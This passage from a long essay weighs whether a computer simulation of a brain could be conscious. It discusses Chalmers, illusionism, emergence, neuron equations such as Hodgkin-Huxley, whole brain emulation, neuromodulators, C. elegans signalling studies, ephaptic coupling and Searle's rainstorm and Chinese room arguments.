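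Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers also raised a technical problem with the argument. Chalmers counts facts about space and time as structural, but elsewhere he defines spatial terms by the spatial experiences that things cause in us. On that definition, some structural facts do imply facts about experience, which makes the second step false. Roelofs argues in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small change to the wording avoids this problem, and that there are independent reasons for making it. The more serious objections are about whether anything beyond structure and dynamics needs explaining, and whether a failure to deduce something shows anything about nature.

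### Illusionism and the comparison with life

Illusionists reject the second step. They hold that once scientists have explained everything a brain does, including why people are so convinced that they have an indescribable inner life, nothing is left to explain. Daniel Dennett defended this position for decades, and Keith Frankish named it illusionism. Illusionists accept that people see, feel pain and report what they feel, but deny that any of this involves a further property that an explanation of the brain's functions would leave out.

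Illusionism looks stronger when we apply it to a simulation. Suppose a program simulates Mary's brain. When the simulated Mary sees a simulated tomato, she says she has learned something no physics book could have taught her. The rules for neurons completely explain why the program produces this statement. If similar rules explain why the real Mary says the same thing, her statement is not good evidence of anything beyond structure and function.

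Chalmers replies that this removes only one kind of evidence. Other people may no longer have a reason to infer from Mary's words that she has experiences of the disputed kind, but Mary doesn't learn that she is in pain by listening to herself say so. He thinks illusionists deny something obvious, so they need exceptionally strong arguments, though he admits that the debate usually ends in a clash of intuitions. An experiment probably couldn't settle it, since both sides can accept the same predictions about what Mary will do and say.

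Illusionists often compare consciousness with life. Many biologists once believed in vitalism, the view that no arrangement of ordinary matter could be alive without some extra ingredient. Vitalism died out after biochemistry and genetics explained growth, metabolism and reproduction. Dennett suggested that a vitalist could have mistakenly insisted that these explanations left a "hard problem" of life unsolved. People who say the same about consciousness may be making the same mistake.

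Chalmers answers that the vitalists had a different worry. They agreed that growth, reproduction and so on were what needed explaining, but doubted that physical mechanisms could produce them. Biologists answered that doubt by finding the mechanisms. Chalmers grants that physical mechanisms can probably do everything the brain does, and asks why experience accompanies that activity.

Broad is a good test case because he took the vitalist side about life and wrote about experience in the same book. He rejected the idea of a special living ingredient, partly because nobody can take one out of a living man and revive a corpse with it. He preferred the view that living bodies follow laws of their own, which biologists could find only by studying living bodies. Even so, he thought that being alive just meant behaving in certain ways, but he didn't think the same of experiences such as the smell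 of ammonia.

I think Chalmers is right about what most vitalists were asking, so the history of life doesn't show that experience is just another function, but it does show that people can be very confident, and wrong, about what physical mechanisms can't do. That is a reason for caution about the second step, which relies heavily on what we can imagine.

### A gap in understanding or a gap in nature

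Other physicalists accept that nobody could deduce experience from the physical facts, but deny that anything follows about what exists. They compare consciousness with water. People had the concept of water long before they had the concept of H2O, and analysing the two concepts could not have revealed that they refer to the same thing. In the same way, pain might be a brain state, even though the concepts are so different that the identity always seems surprising. On this view, Mary learns an old fact in a new way when she sees the tomato.

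Broad overlooked this possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* points out that he meant emergence to be a feature of the world but defined it by what people can deduce. The archangel's ignorance shows a gap between two kinds of knowledge, but it takes a further argument to show that there are two kinds of thing.

Chalmers objects that water is a bad comparison. Someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that the stuff in rivers and lakes is H2O, because H2O is what flows, freezes and fills them, but they couldn't work out in the same way that a brain state is pain. That identity would have to be a basic principle that nothing else explains, and elsewhere in science such principles are laws of nature. He calls presenting such a law as an identity "more akin to theft than to honest toil". Some physicalists reply that identities never need explaining.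 Others trace the gap between physical facts and experience to peculiarities of our concepts of experience, which Chalmers considers the most interesting reply.

If these physicalists are right, consciousness is nothing over and above the physical facts, but a programmer still couldn't read it off a simulation as they could a flock's alignment. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, uses "Weak" for any emergence compatible with physicalism, and argues that some cases of consciousness are plausibly Weak. This test differs from Bedau's, and it leaves open which physical state pain is, and so whether a computer could have it.

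### Consciousness as a very complex emergent property

Perhaps the most direct defence of premise 2 comes from biology. Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, argue that consciousness is an ordinary case of weak emergence, and that it seems special only because it is so complex. They describe three levels:

- Life began at least 3.7 billion years ago, with cells that maintain and reproduce themselves.
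- Nervous systems appeared about 580 million years ago. Feinberg and Mallatt think that animals with only simple brains, such as most worms, are not conscious. A roundworm can follow a scent, but if it loses the trail it can only search without a target.
- Consciousness appeared between 560 and 520 million years ago, in animals with what Feinberg and Mallatt call special neurobiological features. These include many types of neuron, maps of the surroundings in the brain, memory, and dense two-way connections between brain regions.

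Feinberg and Mallatt then compare these features with a general list of what emergent systems share, such as many interacting parts, several levels of organisation, and influence in both directions between levels. Conscious brains have all of them to an extreme degree. They conclude that consciousness differs from other emergent properties only in degree.

The comparison makes a good case that the special features are emergent, but a much weaker one that experience follows from them. To find out which animals are conscious, Feinberg and Mallatt assumed that an animal has conscious images if several of its senses feed into maps that converge in its brain, and that it has feelings if it can learn in complex ways to seek what helps it and avoid what harms it. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they already include a connection between neural organisation and experience that Chalmers says nobody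 can derive.

Feinberg and Mallatt accept that an "experiential" gap remains between studying a brain from the outside and being the animal that has it, but they don't think it threatens physicalism. They explain part of the gap by life, arguing that a living thing has its own body and so its own point of view. They support the claim that consciousness emerges in the ordinary way, but they think life is part of what it emerges from. This complicates the case for simulating consciousness, because a program running on a chip is not obviously alive.

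Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more generally in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that calling something emergent doesn't explain it. You learn just as much about how intelligence works from the sentence "intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" if you cross out "emergent". He doesn't mind people saying that one thing emerges from another if they go on to describe how.

Researchers can describe how pheromone turns a small lead on one branch into an ant trail, and the word "emergent" adds nothing to this account. In the popular version of the argument about consciousness, the word often replaces such an account. Feinberg and Mallatt do better because they name particular features of the brain, but a list of the features that accompany experience does not explain how those features produce it.

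### New forces or new laws

If Chalmers is right that consciousness is strongly emergent, premise 2 is false. But whether a brain simulation could be conscious still depends on the kind of strong emergence. Chalmers distinguishes emergent behaviour from emergent qualities.

In emergent behaviour, the parts of a system do things that the ordinary lower-level laws don't predict. An example would be a neuron that fires because the person is in pain, even though its known inputs leave it just below the firing threshold. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry held a view of this general kind, in which consciousness is at the top of the brain's hierarchy and controls the physical activity below.

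A simulation that used only the known rules would leave that neuron silent. The neurons it connects to would then miss a signal, and the simulated brain would gradually depart from the real one. Researchers could in principle observe the difference, but they would have to interpret it carefully, because a chemical missing from the model or a badly measured synapse could also cause it. In the ant studies, simulated trails went wrong because the model left out something ordinary about ants, and nobody proposed a new force to explain the error.

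Physicists have a strong objection to emergent behaviour. A neuron consists of electrons and atomic nuclei, and well-tested theories predict how these behave. If consciousness pushed neurons around, those predictions would fail inside brains, and there is no good evidence that they do. Bedau called this kind of emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its recent defenders kept citing the same work by Sperry and the chemist Michael Polanyi, most of it about 25 years old, which suggested to him that the idea had led to little research.

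Even if such effects existed, they might not rule out a simulation. Chalmers points out that scientists could describe them with complicated new low-level laws that apply only when matter is arranged in special ways. A programmer who knew those laws could add them to the simulation's rules.

If experiences are emergent qualities, every neuron obeys the ordinary laws of physics, and additional laws determine which experiences go with which physical states. Chalmers calls these psychophysical laws and thinks consciousness depends on the brain through them. Under these laws, two brains in the same physical state have the same experience, though nobody could deduce that from physics alone.

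A simulation of such a brain could reproduce its behaviour exactly, because the rules for neurons would be complete. Whether the simulation was conscious would depend on the psychophysical laws. If they connect experience with functional organisation (the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts), a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Chalmers believes they do, and defends this with an argument about replacing neurons one at a time. If the laws apply only to living tissue, the same program would produce the same words without any experience.

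One objection to this view is that if the ordinary laws account for everything neurons do, they also account for a person's saying "that hurts", and the pain itself seems to make no difference. Philosophers call this epiphenomenalism, and many find it hard to believe. Chalmers leaves open whether consciousness affects behaviour. If it does, he thinks quantum measurement is the most likely place to find the effect.

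A programmer might produce experience by simulating neurons even if nobody can explain how neurons produce it. Parents produce conscious children without being able to derive experience from any rules, and a programmer might do the same if the psychophysical laws cover computers. But simulations of flocks and water are not evidence that these laws cover computers. Those simulations work because the large-scale pattern follows from the rules for the parts, and on Chalmers's view experience doesn't follow from such rules.

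## The rules for neurons, neurotransmitters and fields

Premise 3 is that researchers can find the brain's lower-level rules and a computer can run them. In the everyday version of the argument, these are the rules for neurons, neurotransmitters and electric fields, and scientists know much more about some of these than others. They have had a good equation for the voltage of a nerve fibre since 1952, and the fields follow equations from ordinary physics. The biggest gaps are in the chemistry and in the enormous number of measurements needed to apply the equations to a particular brain.

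### A neuron that leaks and fires

The simplest widely used rule treats a neuron as a leaky container for electric charge. The derivation in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, part of an online neuroscience textbook, needs only basic circuit theory. A neuron's membrane is a good insulator, so incoming current charges it and raises the voltage across it. The insulation isn't perfect, so charge also leaks away, and the leak gets faster as the voltage rises above its resting level:

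τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

Here V is the voltage, V_rest is its resting level, I is the input current and R is the membrane's resistance to the leak. The product R × I, called the drive, is how far above rest the voltage would eventually settle if the neuron never fired. The time constant τ sets how quickly it gets there. Under a second rule, when the voltage reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage to a lower value.

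Suppose that τ is 20 milliseconds, the drive is 20 millivolts and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. A program that advances in steps of one millisecond adds a twentieth of the remaining distance to 20 at every step. The voltage rises by 1 millivolt in the first step, 0.95 in the second and about 0.90 in the third. The exact solution is:

V − V_rest = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

This gives 7.9 millivolts after 10 milliseconds and 12.6 after 20. The voltage reaches 15 when e^(−t/20) has fallen to a quarter, which happens at t = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 milliseconds. If the reset returns the neuron to rest and the input continues, it fires every 28 milliseconds, about 36 times a second. With a drive of 14 millivolts it would never fire, because the voltage would level off below the threshold.

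This leaky integrate-and-fire model leaves out a lot. The programmer has to write in the threshold and the reset. The whole cell has a single voltage, and the model represents when a spike occurs but not its shape. The textbook justifies ignoring the shape on the grounds that a given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information must be in whether and when they occur.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equation

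In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation that produces spikes without a written-in threshold. They worked on the squid's giant axon, an output fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. *CellExcite*, a description of software for simulating electrically active cells, gives the equation for a patch of membrane in this form:

C × dV/dt = −g_Na × m³h × (V − E_Na) − g_K × n⁴ × (V − E_K) − g_L × (V − E_L) + I

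- **C × dV/dt** is the current that charges the membrane. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge.
- **g_Na × m³h × (V − E_Na)** is the current of sodium ions, which are electrically charged atoms. The number g_Na is how well the membrane would conduct sodium with every gate open, and m³h is the fraction of gates that are open. Sodium stops flowing at the voltage E_Na, about +50 millivolts. The resting voltage is about −65, so when the gates open, sodium flows in and the voltage rises.
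- **g_K × n⁴ × (V − E_K)** is the potassium current. Potassium stops flowing at about −77 millivolts, so at rest it flows out and lowers the voltage.
- **g_L × (V − E_L)** is a constant leak, as in the simpler model.
- **I** is the input current.

The three gate variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1. Each one drifts toward a target that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage. For m, the rule is:

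dm/dt = (target − m) / time constant

The exponents came from a guess about the mechanism. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, Hodgkin and Huxley noticed that both currents start after a delay but shut off quickly. They supposed that several charged particles must all move into position before ions can pass, and that the flow stops as soon as one moves back. If each of four particles has probability n of being in position, the probability that all four are in position is n⁴. When n is 0.3, fewer than 1 percent of the potassium gates are open, and when n is 0.7, 24 percent are.

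A small rise in voltage increases m and opens some sodium gates. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates. Above a threshold, the sodium current exceeds the leak and potassium currents, and the voltage shoots up. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops again. Until h recovers, the neuron can't easily fire again. The threshold, the shape of the spike and the recovery period all follow from the equation, much as a flock's common heading follows from the rules for birds.

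*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying a human brain in software, reports that calculating one spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. The results matched real spikes closely. But *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their curves to measurements of large patches of membrane. Single channels open and shut at random, and the variables m, h and n average over thousands of them. So the best-known rule for neurons is already coarse-grained, meaning it treats many detailed states as one.

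The equation also covers only two kinds of gated channel, which is enough for the squid's axon, but neurons in a human brain have many more. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a count of at least 143 genes in the family of channels that respond to voltage, and expect that neuroscientists haven't yet found all the channels that matter.

Equations that need less computation can produce the same firing patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom report a comparison by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, who counted how many features of real neural firing each model could reproduce. The basic integrate-and-fire model reproduced 3 features and took 5 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley equation reproduced 19 and took 1,200 operations. Izhikevich's own equation reproduced 21 and took 13 operations, although its two variables don't correspond to actual ion channels.

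Someone who only wants realistic spikes should probably use Izhikevich's equation. But its workings are invented, like the fixed-distance rule for flocks, so it may not be good enough for premise 4.

### Neurons with branches

Both equations treat the neuron, or a patch of it, as having the same voltage everywhere. Real neurons have long branches, called dendrites, that receive most of the incoming signals, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can be very different from the voltage in the cell body. In a multi-compartment model, the programmer divides the cell into short pieces. Each piece gets its own Hodgkin-Huxley equation, with its own mix of channels, and an extra term for the current from each neighbouring piece:

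current from neighbour = conductance of the link × (neighbour's voltage − own voltage)

Each piece must be short enough that the voltage inside it is nearly uniform. Along an unbranched fibre, 100 to 200 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) is usually short enough, but heavily branched cells need pieces of about 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate roughly one piece per synapse, or 10,000 for a typical neuron and 10^15 for a human brain.

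Signals that arrive close together on one branch of a neuron can combine into a larger response than the sum of their separate effects, so parts of a single neuron can act like small networks. A model with one voltage per cell can't reproduce this, but a model with a few compartments may be enough for most purposes. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a review which concluded that such reduced models can perform most of the computations with a known biological role.

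A simulation running at the brain's own speed needs about 10^17 operations per second if it models each of 100 billion neurons as a single Hodgkin-Huxley patch. The fastest scientific supercomputers can do that. With 10,000 compartments per neuron, it needs about 10^21, more than a hundred times what they can do. A slower simulation would still follow the same rules, so the amount of computation needed isn't a deep objection to premise 3. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), simulations of mammalian brains are now limited less by raw speed than by memory and how fast processors can exchange data.

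### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged possible brain simulations in eleven levels. The first three describe the brain by its functions, its regions or the average activity of its neurons, and leave out individual spikes. The integrate-and-fire model belongs to level 4 and a multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model to level 5.

| Level | What the simulation tracks | What it leaves out |
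|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses | Ion channels and most voltage differences within a cell |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages | Most of the chemistry inside and between cells |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | Proteins and the activity of genes |
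| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | How proteins join up, and where they sit in the cell |
| 8 and 9. Protein complexes | Also the states and locations of joined proteins | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position of each molecule | Quantum interactions |
| 11. Quantum | Interactions in and between molecules | Nothing known to matter in a brain |

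At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom polled experts on which level a brain emulation would need. A brain emulation reproduces a brain's internal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, as well as its outputs. Most answers fell between levels 4 and 6, though two participants thought that early attempts might need level 8 or 9. The poll was informal, and the participants were interested in the project. The workshop deliberately avoided the philosophy of mind, so the answers are guesses about what the brain needs to function, not what it needs to be conscious.

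The hope is that the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a cut-off below which a simulation can omit the details. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer will do from its logical operations and ignore the exact currents in its chips, because small variations in the currents don't change a 0 into a 1. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the brain might have a cut-off at the synapse, where a simple rule for the strength of a signal could replace the detailed chemistry. They also accepted that brain emulation isn't feasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

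Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later criticised the roadmap on this point. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the AI research institute MIRI, he said that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and didn't explicitly address system identification, which means working out an unknown system's rules from how it responds to inputs. Koene considered this fundamental to the question of detail, and he seems right, because a scan can show that a synapse is large without showing what it does. The question was still open in 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues listed it among the field's main problems.

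### Synapses and their missing numbers

In most models, a synapse is one more term on the right-hand side of the Hodgkin-Huxley equation:

−g_syn × s × (V − E_syn)

The variable s jumps when a spike arrives and then decays, often within a few milliseconds, as the neurotransmitter disappears. The strength of the synapse is g_syn, and E_syn is the voltage toward which it pulls the neuron. For glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, E_syn is about 0 millivolts, so the synapse pulls a neuron at −65 millivolts up toward firing. For GABA, the main inhibitory neurotransmitter, E_syn is often around −75 millivolts, so the synapse pulls the same neuron down, away from firing.

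Synapses also change with use. Repeated spikes can strengthen or weaken a synapse for a fraction of a second, and modellers usually represent this with one to three extra variables. Learning requires longer-lasting changes, some of which depend on whether the sending or the receiving neuron fired first, to within five milliseconds. Researchers have identified about 200 chemicals involved in such changes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters had observed, but they had no firm estimate.

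Modellers know what the equations look like but lack most of the numbers to put into them. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, it doesn't include the strength of the synapses, the electrical properties of the membranes, the firing thresholds or how these change as the animal learns. Researchers traditionally measure these properties by attaching an electrode to each neuron by hand, which they can do for about three neurons at a time.

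Modellers often fill the gap by adjusting the numbers until the simulation behaves correctly. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested how far this can be trusted in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They simulated the small network that drives part of a lobster's stomach, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed, repeating order. They combined several versions of each model neuron with a range of strengths for each synapse, which gave more than 20 million networks. About 20 percent of these fired in the right order. Some 450,000, about 2 percent of the total, also had timing within the range recorded from real lobsters, and the synapse strengths and channel properties of these networks varied widely.

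A modeller who wants a working rhythm doesn't need exactly the right numbers. Animals seem to use the same freedom, since individuals with similar rhythms can have quite different channels and synapses. So a modeller who has matched the rhythm hasn't necessarily found the numbers of any real animal.

The difference can show up under stress. When Marder's group warmed the same kind of network taken from crabs, the rhythm persisted across the temperatures the animals normally meet. At higher temperatures it broke down, in different ways in different animals. Similarly, the two rules for simulated starlings were hard to tell apart until a predator arrived. Researchers therefore need to disturb the system as well as watch it to find the right numbers.

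### Chemicals that change the rules

Neuromodulators don't fit well into the picture so far, in which fixed rules run on a fixed wiring diagram. They are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often at a distance from where they are released. Dopamine and serotonin are examples, and many others are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids. A neuromodulator can change g_K, g_syn or the speed of the gates, so quantities in the equations that a modeller has treated as constants start to vary. By strengthening some connections and silencing others, it can make the same wiring work as a different circuit.

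Neuromodulators also spread without following the wiring between neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which the dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away. At the synapse density that Zanichelli and colleagues report for a piece of mouse cortex, a sphere of that radius contains about 17,000 synapses, though only cells with the right receptors would respond. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes, can travel five to ten times as far.

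A program can include all of this if it has a rule for how each chemical spreads and breaks down, and another for what each receptor does to the cell. But many of these rules are missing. By 2008 researchers knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected the list to grow. They thought a successful emulation would probably need all of them, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that most brain models still left neuromodulation out.

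The best evidence of how much work this takes comes from *C. elegans*, a roundworm one millimetre long with about 300 neurons. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of its wiring since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested whether signals follow that map. They bred worms whose neurons could be switched on by light and glowed when active. They activated one neuron in the head every 30 seconds and recorded the responses of the others, for up to 40 minutes per worm. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

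Randi and colleagues compared these responses with a simulation built from the connectome. They estimated each connection's strength from its number of synapses, and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses did tend to have larger real ones, but overall the simulation predicted response sizes less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair. The fit was still poor after the researchers used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every connection in the connectome.

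One reason is that some signals don't travel through the wiring. The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and similar chemicals. Signaling in these worms matched the connectome somewhat better. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate only by diffusing chemicals. For example, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should hardly have responded according to the connectome, but those responses were weak or absent in the mutants. Some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second, so they aren't all slow background influences.

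The experiment doesn't show that neuropeptides explain the whole mismatch. Even the mutants fitted the connectome poorly, and the simulation relied on assumptions about timing and other properties that may be wrong. The worms were immobilised, and their added genes made them less active than normal worms. A worm is also tiny, so chemicals reach most of its neurons quickly, but they might act more slowly or more locally in a mammal's brain.

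In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023), Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues worked out which neurons make which neuropeptides and which have receptors for them, then drew a link wherever a signal could pass. The resulting network is much denser than the wiring diagram, and its busiest neurons include some that biologists had barely studied. It shows which neurons could influence each other, but not how strongly or when. One of its predictions has independent support. The network identifies a pair of neurons called AVD as a hub whose cells respond to their own neuropeptides, which implies that the left and right cells can signal to each other. Randi and colleagues found that activating the right cell excites the left one, despite almost no wiring between them, and that the effect disappears in the mutants.

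Modellers can use these measurements as targets for their simulations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) stimulated the neurons of a simulated worm circuit one at a time and compared the responses with those Randi and colleagues had recorded. This is the sort of system identification Koene asked for, but it covers a few hundred neurons at most, and no one can yet stimulate every neuron in a human brain in turn.

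### Electric fields

Fields sound like the most mysterious item on the list, but they are the easiest to calculate. When current leaves a neuron through a small patch of membrane, it spreads out through the surrounding fluid. In uniform tissue, the electric potential at a distance r from the patch is:

potential = I / (4πσr)

Here I is the current and σ is how well the tissue conducts. Take a current of 1 nanoampere, a distance of 50 micrometres and a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre:

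potential = 10^−9 / (4π × 0.3 × 0.00005) ≈ 0.000005 volts

That is about 5 microvolts, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the 15 millivolts the integrate-and-fire neuron needed to reach its threshold. The current must also return to the cell elsewhere, which cancels part of the effect. If it returns through a patch 100 micrometres from the same point, that patch contributes about −2.7 microvolts and the total falls by about half.

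To find the field, a program adds up the contributions from every compartment of every neuron. A multi-compartment model has already calculated the currents that produce these contributions, so the field requires no new biological rules. Real tissue isn't uniform, so an accurate calculation also needs a map of how conductivity varies. When thousands of neurons act together, their contributions add up to a field of a millivolt or more.

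Such a field can influence the neurons that produce it, because the voltage across a neuron's membrane is the difference in electric potential between the inside and the outside. Neuroscientists call this influence ephaptic coupling. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom rated it as only "possible" that an emulation would need to include it. They estimated that a grid fine enough to represent the field throughout a human brain would take about 10 terabytes of memory, which is little compared with what the rest of the simulation would need.

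Later experiments gave more reason to take ephaptic coupling into account. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues applied weak oscillating fields to slices of rat cortex and measured the voltage inside and outside several neurons at once. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt, too little to make a resting neuron fire. But in neurons that were already firing, the fields shifted the timing of the spikes so that they tended to fall at the same point in each cycle of the field. The effect was strongest for fields under 8 cycles per second.

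Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues (2019) found a larger effect in slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and described it in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically by a mechanism consistent with ephaptic coupling*. Slow waves of activity travelled along the slice at about 10 centimetres per second, and kept going at the same speed after the researchers blocked the synapses. An opposing electric field could stop them. The waves also crossed a complete cut through the tissue if the two pieces stayed close together. No spike or synapse could carry a signal across the cut, so the field is the most likely explanation. But fields may have more influence in a slice, where the cells are unusually synchronised, than in an intact brain.

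In *Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity*, Lee, Kozalakis and colleagues (2024) applied electric fields to rodent and human neurons to test which types of cell respond. Excitatory cells followed both slow and fast fields, while the main inhibitory types followed mostly fast ones. They traced the difference to each cell type's excitability, which a good compartment model should already include.

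The evidence from living brains is less direct. In *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (2023), Pinotsis and Miller analysed recordings from monkeys remembering a location, and argued that the brain's electric field helps coordinate the neurons. They inferred this from statistical patterns without changing the field, so something else that affects both the field and the neurons could explain those patterns.

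If ephaptic coupling matters, a simulation without it would get some spikes wrong, and the programmer could fix this by adding a term to the equations. Some theories go further and identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. Calculating the field's effect on spikes doesn't address that claim, because the claim is about what experience is.

### Chaos, noise and the weather

Even with perfect rules, no simulation could predict a particular brain's exact behavior for long. One reason is chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. Suppose the difference between a brain and its simulation starts at a billionth of a millivolt and doubles every 10 milliseconds. After 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds, it exceeds a millivolt, which is enough to change when a neuron fires. The doubling time is only an illustration, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that a network of three neurons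 can be chaotic. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision.

The other reason is noise. Ion channels open at random, synapses often fail to release their neurotransmitter, and some chemical reactions in a synapse involve so few molecules that chance determines the outcome. A brain started twice from the same state would behave differently each time. So a simulation that drifts away from the original doesn't necessarily have the wrong rules.

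Weather forecasting has the same problem. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day three months from now, because small errors in today's measurements grow too fast. But a climate model can produce a realistic Norwegian winter, with about the right number of storms, even if none of them matches a real one. Similarly, a brain simulation with the right rules and realistic random noise could produce a typical future that the brain could have had. The flock model of Vicsek and colleagues also includes random errors, and people accept it as a simulation of flocking even though its birds don't copy the flight of particular starlings.

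In a climate model, errors in today's temperatures fade into the general uncertainty, but a wrong rule for how clouds form makes every simulated winter wrong in the same direction. Leaving a neuromodulator out of a brain simulation might cause this second kind of error. To behave typically for a particular person, the simulation would also need that person's synapses, which store memories and habits and shape brain activity as mountains and oceans shape the weather.

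Under premise 4, a simulation only has to produce a typical future for the brain. If one ion channel in your brain had opened a moment later this morning, your thoughts might have been different, but you would still have been conscious. So chaos and noise hardly affect the argument about consciousness, though they make it hard to predict a person.

Noise even helps answer Seth's worry that a digital computer can't run the brain's continuous quantities exactly. Suppose that a field fluctuates by 1 millivolt and the background noise is 10 microvolts. Any detail smaller than a hundredth of the fluctuation is then lost in the noise. A computer that stores the value with 7 bits can distinguish 128 steps, so its rounding errors are smaller than the noise, and ordinary software uses 32 or 64 bits. For the worry to stand, the brain would need a process whose infinitely fine detail survives the noise,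 or physics that no computer can even approximate. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of either.

### Which simplifications are safe

As with flocks, researchers can test a simplified model of spiking against measurements of real neurons. Izhikevich's equation matches those measurements for many firing patterns. The worm simulation failed a similar test, partly because it left out signals that travel between neurons outside their wired connections.

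Consciousness has no agreed measure of this kind, but anaesthesia offers a partial substitute. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, works largely by making GABA's inhibitory effect last longer, so s decays more slowly in the synapse equation. Patients given enough propofol lose consciousness and afterwards usually report remembering nothing. The duration of inhibition therefore matters for human consciousness, and a simulation that ignored it would miss something important.

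But propofol also changes when neurons fire, so the experiment can't show whether inhibition matters only through its effect on firing or whether the chemistry matters in its own right. If only the firing matters, Izhikevich's equation, which takes little compute, might be good enough for a conscious simulation. Otherwise, a model could reproduce every spike and still omit what consciousness depends on.

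## What a simulation has and what it only represents

Suppose that neuroscientists find every rule that matters and a computer runs them all. To conclude that the computer is conscious, we still need premise 4, which is that a simulation that reproduces the brain's workings has what the brain has. The usual objection is that simulated water doesn't make anything wet.

Premise 4 only covers properties that result from the brain's workings, but wetness also results from the workings of water. Water soaks into a towel because its molecules attract one another and stick to the fibres. A programmer can include these forces in a molecular simulation and predict how the water spreads, but the simulation doesn't make anything wet. So reproducing a thing's workings doesn't, in general, reproduce their results. Anyone who thinks it does for brains needs a reason to think that consciousness differs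 from wetness in this respect.

### Searle's rainstorm

The best-known version of the objection comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he argued against what he called strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He wrote that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn the neighbourhood down, or that a simulated rainstorm will "leave us all drenched", and he saw no more reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. He thought the same about love and pain, and accused people who expect otherwise of confusing simulation with duplication. He also pointed out that nobody hopes to get milk by simulating lactation, or sugar by simulating photosynthesis.

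The paper is about intentionality, which makes a mental state about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle later made the same comparison for consciousness, writing in his book *Consciousness and Language* that a computer model of consciousness is no more conscious than a model of rainstorms in London is wet (quoted in Reichert, 2026, *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*).

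Searle's main argument, the Chinese room, was a different one. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside send in questions in Chinese and get sensible answers, but the man doesn't understand a word. He does everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

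Some critics replied that the program should simulate the neurons of a native Chinese speaker, firing by firing, which is very close to the argument about consciousness. In response, Searle imagined the man operating water pipes instead of handling symbols. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. Once he has turned all the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and absurd to suggest that the two together do. In his view, such a simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings and leaves out the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

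Searle's water pipes are a less convincing example than his man in the room, because nobody has a reliable intuition about what a plumbing system with as many connections as a human brain could do. Searle added that the man could instead do all the neuron firings in his imagination, but no person could keep track of even a tiny fraction of them.

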